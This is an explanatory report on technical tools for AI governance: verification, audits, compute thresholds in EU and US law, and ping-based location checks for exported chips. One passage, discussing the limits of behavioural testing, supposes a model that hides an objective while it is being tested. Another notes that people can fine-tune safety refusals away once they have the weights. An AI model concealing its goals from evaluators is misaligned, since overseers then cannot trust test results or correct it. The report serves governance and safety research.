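# Technical prerequisites for AI governance: verification, security, evaluation and compute infrastructure

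## Why rules for AI depend on technical means of checking them

AI governance means making, carrying out and enforcing decisions about artificial intelligence. Governments do this through statutes, export controls and treaties, and companies through their own policies. Most of these instruments depend on someone being able to tell whether a rule applies to a particular model or machine, whether the people it binds are following it, and what to do if they aren't. For example, a law requiring developers to test dangerous models before release changes little unless someone can identify those models and tell a thorough test from a careless one.

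These abilities are partly technical, and researchers have so far built only some of the tools. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, lists 101 example research questions about what is missing. Its appendix on method describes many of these problems as "technical prerequisites" for dealing with larger challenges, including the misuse of AI and inadequate oversight of it. But it claims only that verification can "partially" address inadequate oversight and that advances in security and assessment "could" reduce misuse. Partial help is less than the word "prerequisite" suggests, so the claim needs closer examination.

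### Models, chips and claims about them

A modern AI model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights step by step. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and can also alter it by further training, known as fine-tuning, without asking the developer.

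Training and inference both use compute, meaning processing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. The chips are AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, and a large data centre holds thousands of them. A single training run takes far more compute than producing a single answer, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference used most AI compute overall, because so many people use the models.

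The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips perform. FLOPS means operations per second; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOPS to a flow. A chip that sustains one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in the 86,400 seconds of a day. At that rate, 1,200 chips need a little under 100 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

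Regulators are interested in compute because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, outsiders can detect it, count it and deny it to particular buyers, and because a few firms dominate key steps in chipmaking. Data, algorithms and weights have none of these properties, since people can copy them easily. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

Developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines these frameworks as typically sets of if-then commitments, in which the developer applies stated protections if a model reaches a stated capability. Someone has to run an evaluation to find out whether the model has reached it.

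Verification, as distinct from evaluation, means checking a claim without having to trust the party that makes it. The party making the claim is called the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes capability tests as evaluation, along with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Audits, certification and attestation fall under verification. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that a chip produces about its own identity or the software it runs, and it is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the chip.

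Reuel and colleagues distinguish verification from assessment, their word for evaluation in a broad sense. For example, finding out what data went into a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim that a particular dataset went into it is verification.

### What technical AI governance covers

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance of AI. They leave out work that directly makes systems safer or more capable, except where it also serves governance.

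Such work has three uses in their account. It can identify where a rule is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in video generation can warn lawmakers earlier about convincing deepfakes. It can also inform a choice between rules, since whether registration works better than disclosure, or advance checks better than later penalties, may depend on technical details. Finally, it can improve the options themselves. If outsiders could reliably test a model by sending it queries, regulators could order more thorough third-party audits than they can today.

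The catalogue itself is a grid. One axis holds six capacities, the things that people need to be able to do:

- assessment: evaluating systems and their effects on society
- access: interacting with systems, including their internals, and obtaining data about them
- verification: checking claims about how a system came about and how it behaves
- security: protecting systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised use
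- operationalisation: turning legal and ethical aims into technical procedures and standards
- ecosystem monitoring: following how the field, its supply chains and its effects develop

The other axis has four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Each of the first four capacities is paired with each target. For example, determining where a chip is falls under verification and compute. Operationalisation and monitoring apply across all four targets.

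Reuel and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for technical work on AI governance and found nothing. They then built the grid through interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. They acknowledge that it reflects those experts' views and that no ground truth exists to test it against. Because it deliberately omits labour markets, relations between states and other institutional matters, it cannot show how much of any governance failure is technical. It is also partly out of date, since it treats US Executive Order 14110, which made developers report very large training runs, as current law, while *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that order as revoked.

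### Evaluation, access, verification and security in practice

The first obstacle to evaluating a language model is that testers cannot try every possible input. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows roughly 50,000^20, or 10^94, different inputs of only 20 tokens. By one estimate, the observable universe contains 10^80 particles. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs might reveal harmful behaviour. If a harmful ability does not appear, the model may lack it, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Reuel and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm.

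Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had one. Such tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias. Their position paper relies more on logic than on measurement. The argument rules out proof, but many varied tests can still provide evidence against a hidden objective, as long as the model cannot recognise that it is being tested. Examining the model's internal computations is the obvious alternative, but Seth and Sankarapu do not think that method is mature enough to establish the absence of a hidden objective on its own.

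Outside evaluators usually have black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read answers. Auditors need white-box access to study a model's weights, but developers worry that this could lead to theft. One proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. The developer loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the tests, and the auditor gets the results without seeing the weights. Nvidia built such an area into its H100 chip. As of 2024, however, Reuel and colleagues found that most implementations did not extend across the chips of a cluster, and that too few independent researchers had tested their security on AI chips.

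Suppose an inspector has to verify a developer's claim that it trained a model only on licensed text. The inspector can read every line of the declared dataset and still not know whether the developer used another one. In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the developer hands over the training data, weights and code, and the verifier checks that training on those data would produce those weights. Reuel and colleagues report that the protocol has serious gaps. It can miss small additions of harmful data, and it does not work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. It also requires the developer to reveal the material it most wants to keep secret.

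Security matters, for example, when a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, often with a small amount of data. Researchers have tried to make such retraining harder, or to make models resistant to learning from harmful data, but in 2024 these techniques were too new to know how well they worked. If they fail, anyone who steals the weights can remove a safeguard, even one that passed every test before release.

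### Four questions to ask of a rule

Four questions apply to a rule for AI: what it regulates, what anyone can observe, who can check it, and what happens after a breach. Two hypothetical rules show how much can go wrong between deciding what to regulate and responding to a breach.

To limit misuse, a law might let developers offer help with finding software vulnerabilities only to verified security professionals. The rule governs how the help is used, but a defender and an attacker may type the same request. The developer can observe requests and answers and run an automated classifier over them, but attackers disguise their requests as legitimate work. Checking falls to the developer by default, because it holds the logs and they contain private conversations. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues knew of no provider that had made its interaction data widely available. After a breach of the rule,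 the developer can restrict the user, limit the capability or shut the model down. These measures don't affect a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's computers, so the rule may work tolerably for a model that the developer hosts but not once the weights leak.

A law that requires an independent audit before a model goes on sale can easily leave unclear what the auditor must examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts a duty to audit as a verification provision only if the text specifies what the audit examines. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that a finding apply to a defined service under stated conditions, not to a developer or a product brand. The auditor examines the version that the developer supplied on a certain date. Developers update their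 models often, sometimes without notice, so a customer cannot tell whether the model on sale is the one that passed.

Reuel and colleagues describe a possible fix. The audited system runs inside trusted execution environments, which issue a certificate of exactly what the auditor examined, and a public registry stores it. A customer requests a fresh certificate with each answer and compares it with the one in the registry. The scheme requires a good deal of extra computing, and developers may change their models more often than auditors can re-examine them. Even where it works, a mismatch shows only that something has changed. Some authority still has to decide whether the change matters and whether to suspend the product.

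Seth and Sankarapu propose a way to measure how far outside evaluators' access falls short of what AI rules require. They rank access on five levels: observing behaviour, reading documents, partial access to the internals, full access to the internals, and access embedded in the state. For each law or guideline, they compare the level needed for the evidence it accepts with the level outside evaluators routinely have, and call the difference the audit gap. In all seven of their main cases, the evaluators' access was insufficient for at least one claim. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, and it uses the voluntary access agreements of 2024 and 2025 as its baseline.

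This report also uses these four questions to assess the eight cases that follow: compute thresholds in law, export controls on chips, danger thresholds for models, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, models on restricted release, audits, and the two parts of a possible US–China agreement (finding the chips and checking what they compute).

### Three senses of "prerequisite"

Some rules cannot operate without a particular technical tool. For example, a duty that begins at a certain number of FLOP has no practical effect until someone can count the FLOP used.

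More often, the tool is needed to enforce the rule. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated media to be detectable, but Reuel and colleagues judged in 2024 that the available detection tools could not meet that requirement. An honest company can still label its output, but authorities lack a reliable way to catch companies that don't. Compliance therefore depends on goodwill, concern for reputation and occasional leaks.

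Verification matters more when the parties to an agreement distrust each other. A national regulator that doubts a company's claim can demand documents, send inspectors and protect employees who come forward. Rival governments have little of this power over each other, and, as in arms control, either may refuse to sign anything it cannot check. The lack of a way to check compliance can therefore prevent a rule from being agreed at all. Checks need not rely on technology alone, since inspectors in a data centre may be able to verify things that a chip cannot.

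The consequences of finding a method unreliable therefore depend on which sense applies. Such a finding may make a treaty unworkable but only inconvenience a domestic regulator that has other sources of information.

### Doubts about the technical approach

The general objection is to techno-solutionism, the habit of answering political and moral problems with technical fixes, often without democratic control and while creating new problems. Reuel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance, and that some problems, such as giving affected countries a say in international decisions, depend mainly on non-technical means. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Bucknall (2024) described technical work as strictly serving social and political solutions. According to a summary published by the think tank interface,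 a purely technical approach is unlikely to succeed.

That reply accepts the principle but leaves open which problems are which. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried to sort them for two procurement checklists used by public bodies. They divided the requirements into those that experts can check now, those that await technical progress, and those that need other disciplines as well. Fairness shows why the third group exists. Statisticians can compute several measures of it, but the choice among them is a dispute about values. Reuel and colleagues also point out that a licensing scheme based on unreliable evaluations may create a false sense of security.

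A second worry is surveillance. Hardware that reports on large training runs could also report on people who use the same chips for lawful purposes, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that governments would gain too much control. It also offers the counterargument that authoritarian states already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so the additional harm is unclear. This counterargument is weak, because the additional harm may still be large.

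Under the scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the user of the chips always knows what they are proving and can refuse an unlawful demand. But the option to refuse protects people only where courts uphold it. It also does nothing about mechanisms that restrict what a chip can do, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies as enforcement, separate from monitoring and verification. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing altogether, which seems the most practical protection for ordinary users. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), much of the required functionality exists on today's chips, but nobody had yet proven hardware monitoring at scale.

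Giving auditors access to a model also makes it harder to secure. Every auditor who has the weights is one more person who could lose them, and even slight access reveals something about the model. Researchers have worked out the width of a language model's internal layers from the scores it assigns to possible next words, although it is unclear how much a thief could do with that. Reuel and colleagues do not claim to remove this conflict, and they do not expect one governance regime to use all the tools in their catalogue.

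Finally, a rule may have to exist before anyone develops the means of checking it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe a similar problem, a "technical deficit" among legislatures and regulators, who struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. But they conclude instead that governments should set the goals and let a market develop the methods. On this view, a legislature that waits for finished tools may never get them, because nobody pays for a means of checking a duty that does not exist.

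The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train dangerous models. The rule had created demand for such methods, but they were slower to develop. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues still found considerable disagreement over whether they would work, whether they would keep users' data confidential, and how easily a determined buyer could get around them.

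## Measuring training runs for the compute thresholds in law

A law on advanced AI has to identify the models it covers, preferably before they reach the public. The European Union, California and New York all start with a compute threshold. Stricter duties apply if the developer used more than a stated number of operations to train a model.

### The thresholds in force

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classes them as posing systemic risk if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold was unchanged from the original Act as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

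The provider of such a model, usually its developer, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative test is 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to produce language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers,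 but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries tasks and receives scores for its attempts). Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, uses the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

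### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model. For a standard language model, total training compute is approximately

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The network uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, when it processes the token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

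The second method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of both methods because Meta published unusually full details. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

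6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware count, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision Meta used. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, and at 40% the result is

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Across the utilisation range, the hardware count is 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is 10% to 25% above the count from the model. The gap probably has several causes. Chip-hours can include time lost to crashes and restarts, and work done after the main run, while utilisation figures describe a run that is going well. The first formula also omits the work of relating each token to the others in the text, which would add a few per cent to the model count. The two counts would match if the chips had averaged about 35% of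 peak speed over all the hours on the model card.

The gap makes no legal difference for Llama in Europe, since both results are around four times the threshold, but it could matter for a model close to the threshold. The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold.

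### Which inputs only the developer knows

Outsiders can repeat the Llama calculation only because Meta disclosed the inputs. For a closed model, usually only the developer knows the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the utilisation. A cloud company that rents out the chips can count them and the hours they ran, but it may not know how much of that time went into the final model.

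Guessing the missing inputs can introduce large errors. The Commission's worked examples assume a utilisation of 50%. For Llama, that assumption gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The count from the model is 31% lower, just outside the permitted margin.

Even a public parameter count can lead to a wrong estimate of training compute. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

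Erben, Negele and colleagues noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that several companies had released models specialised in reasoning, but only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute. Outsiders still lack the information needed to estimate training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, and no reliable public estimates exist. To know how far a model is above a legal threshold, they depend on what its developer chooses to disclose.

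Regulators are somewhat better placed because an EU provider must report its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two methods, since a false token count would also have to be consistent with the chip-hours. This check requires the developer to have declared the run, so they suggest relying on whistleblowers and the monitoring of large computing clusters for undeclared runs.

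### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate a run's total compute before training begins, because it has to reserve chips and settle the size of the run months ahead. A capability test can't be run until there is a model. The European Commission expects providers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a mass of data. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

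Cost is the other reason. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100. At an assumed round price of $2 an hour, the computing costs $14 million, and a run at California's threshold costs $140 million. Few organisations can spend that much, so a high threshold does not affect most universities and small companies.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the approach. It starts from scaling laws, the observation that models make fewer errors in predicting text as developers train them with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people rely on it. For a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to escape the law also gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler concede that each link between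 compute and risk is only approximate, so compute tracks risk even less closely than it tracks capability.

They therefore recommend using compute only as an initial filter. Developers that cross the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model closely, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. The regulator may also impose precautions at the threshold, provided it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Some false alarms are tolerable because they mostly lead to extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody is then required to investigate it further.

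The EU's procedure partly follows this design. A provider over the threshold may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot make this case by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk that the provider has to manage.

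*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly attributes the measure's popularity to compute being an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that such thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her criticism took too little account of what a threshold is for, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Much of the later evidence concerns how gradually that link has weakened.

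### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a large model, so leaving it out made little difference to the count. But they acknowledged that such later improvements could raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

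To build reasoning models, developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Erben, Heim and colleagues found that pre-training compute had become less correlated with capabilities, and recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. They added that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

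OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show the effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. The research institute Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had focused more on post-training and started from a smaller model. Epoch AI had to infer this, as OpenAI published no totals. If it is right, ranking the two models by compute puts the weaker one first. This matters little for a threshold that both models exceed, but it would matter a good deal if a future flagship model used just under 10^26 operations and so fell outside the American definitions.

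The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each problem and the developer trains it on the best one. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Each token used for training therefore requires 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, more than four times what the standard formula gives. The European Commission includes discarded material, so if a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

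The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Exceptions include safety tests, failed experiments, training separate models that score answers, and generating synthetic data that is publicly available. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that, without a standard method, it remains unresolved which activities should count. Some of the Commission's choices look debatable.

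The most important exception concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compute that went into the larger model, the parent, does not count. Take a developer that uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write 5 trillion tokens, and then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them:

- writing the data: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP
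- training the smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The total of 6.2 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold. Including the parent's own training would raise it to about 4.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The smaller model may keep much of the parent's ability, depending on the task. There is a case for the exception, since one parent can be used to make many smaller models and a company may not know how much compute a supplier used to train the parent. But the exception also lets developers legally build a strong model with a low official compute count. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter on this point, because it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

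Inference compute is also left out of the count, for the simpler reason that it isn't used for training. A reasoning model can improve its answer by working on it for longer, so its capabilities depend partly on how much the user is willing to spend. Two customers can get quite different capabilities from the same weights, even though the training compute is the same.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

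Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better network designs, data and training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t after t years. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60, partly because they measure different things. Low estimates tend to isolate improvements in algorithms, while high ones track how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score has fallen, which also reflects better data and distillation from stronger models.

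If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, one that needs 10^26 FLOP today will fall below the EU's presumption threshold of 10^25 FLOP after log(10) / log(g) years. That takes 25 months if g is 3 and about 7 months if g is 60.

The highest rate is hard to believe over long periods. EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the Act in December 2023, about 2.8 years before October 2026. At a factor of 60 a year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need only about 10^20 now, which one chip sustaining a petaFLOPS could perform in little more than a day. Nobody has trained an equivalent of the best models of 2023 on that budget. The highest rate may hold for certain benchmarks over a short time. At a factor of 3 a year, the same model would now need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

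Meanwhile, Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued after 2023, a run in the same position relative to the largest ones would now need about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting errors look minor by comparison, since a 30% error equals little more than two months of growth.

These two calculations imply opposite changes to the law. A legislator would have to lower the threshold to around 5 × 10^23 to keep covering models with the abilities of a top model from 2023, but raise it to around 5 × 10^26 to cover only the most advanced models at any given time. The rates are rough, so both figures are approximate, but better measurement would not close a thousandfold gap, and the legislator would still have to decide what the threshold is for.

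The AI Act leans towards the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it does not read this as a fixed level. Erben and colleagues likewise advise using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that purpose, 10^25 is now too low. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. But the dangers that justify the law, such as help with cyberattacks, do not shrink when someone else builds a stronger model. A higher threshold would exclude some models that are more capable than those the legislators had in mind in 2023.

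### Adjusting the threshold and adding to it

The simplest response to these problems is for legislators to change the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do through a delegated act, without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them.

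The EU's experience suggests that having the power to revise a threshold is not enough. In 2025 the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a new figure by April, and the consolidated text of July kept the old one. One argument for the delay is that a developer planning a run a year ahead wants to know which rules will apply. Announcing a timetable for revisions in advance would meet most of that concern.

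Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models, but it would also cover many harmless ones and impose duties on developers with few lawyers. Heim and Koessler point out that falling costs already bring smaller companies over a fixed threshold. Lawmakers could require less at the lower threshold, for example a notification and a short set of tests.

Extra criteria can narrow a rule or widen it. The revenue test in California and New York narrows it, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue. This spares start-ups but does nothing to cover a powerful model that took little compute. A capability test could cover such a model if it were an alternative to the compute threshold, but it needs a finished model, or at least a forecast, and so gives up some of the early warning that made compute attractive.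 Another possible criterion is the number of users, though this is zero before release. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure it, on the grounds that some harms, such as those from a biased model, grow with use.

The EU's remaining option is for the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. It can do so if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on criteria that include its size, training data and reach. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts, whose subjects include model classification.

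Designation is the best answer to distillation and efficient training because it does not depend on the compute count. But officials must first notice the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify them. They also need tests good enough to defend the decision if the company contests it, and staff to run those tests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced in February 2025, and a year later the Commission's list of priorities for the Act included the criteria for systemic risk among the items it could postpone.

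## Locating exported AI chips

US export controls on AI chips depend on where the chips are and who holds them, but the US government often loses track of both after the first sale. Congress may soon require a way to verify where exported chips are. Researchers favour doing this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal.

### What the controls forbid and how smugglers evade them

The October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China allow sales licensed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the controls also restrict sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

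The government sometimes changes which chips companies can export. In early December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 case by case, but not its newer Blackwell chips.

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, then a distributor, then one of many small resellers. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, said that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling. He added that factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American police and customs officers have few chances to intercept them.

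Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual scheme for smuggling chips to China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026) maps these routes and includes purchases by universities among them.

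US law makes it hard to hold the original seller responsible when a reseller diverts chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. A foreign reseller that diverts chips breaks US law, but the Justice Department has to indict the people behind it and get them extradited to punish them with more than a fine.

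Some smuggling cases reach court. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

### How many chips reach China

Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, cites an Epoch AI range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, potentially a third of China's computing capacity. The two figures are compatible, since an H100-equivalent is a unit of performance and a newer chip can count as several.

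Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. That would be 10% of China's capacity for training models, though higher estimates put the share at 40%.

These ranges are wide because researchers have to estimate undetected smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice the known amount if they have found half of all smuggling, and ten times if they have found a tenth. Feldgoise says nobody knows which is closer.

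Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at less than 0.5 per cent "in recent court cases". Court cases cover only the diversion that investigators have found, and the spokesperson did not say what total the percentage refers to. If the total were 20 million chips, 0.5 per cent would be 100,000.

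The spokesperson was responding to a discovery by Lava, an Israeli security firm. In October 2026 Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from China, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The internet addresses were Chinese, but The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that such addresses are not definitive, because operators can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. A smuggler can also route traffic from chips in China through another country, so an inspector needs evidence that is harder to fake than an internet address.

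### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a chip with its own secret cryptographic key, which recent AI chips have, and a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
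2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

The number has to be new each time, or a smuggler could record an old answer and replay it. The calculation in the last step is

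maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If a chip's reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal travelled at most 400 km through fibre there and back, so the chip is within 200 km of the sender.

Suppose an exporter sold the chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A response after 2 milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen. Radio signals travel through air faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use that speed and conclude only that the chip is within 300 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen.

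The operator can add delay by holding the answer back or sending it by a roundabout route, but can't remove the time the signal needs to cover the distance. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. For example, if a landmark in Singapore receives the answer after 30 milliseconds, the chip is within 3,000 km, an area that includes both Malaysia and southern China. A chip that is where it should be may also take this long to answer if its connection is slow.

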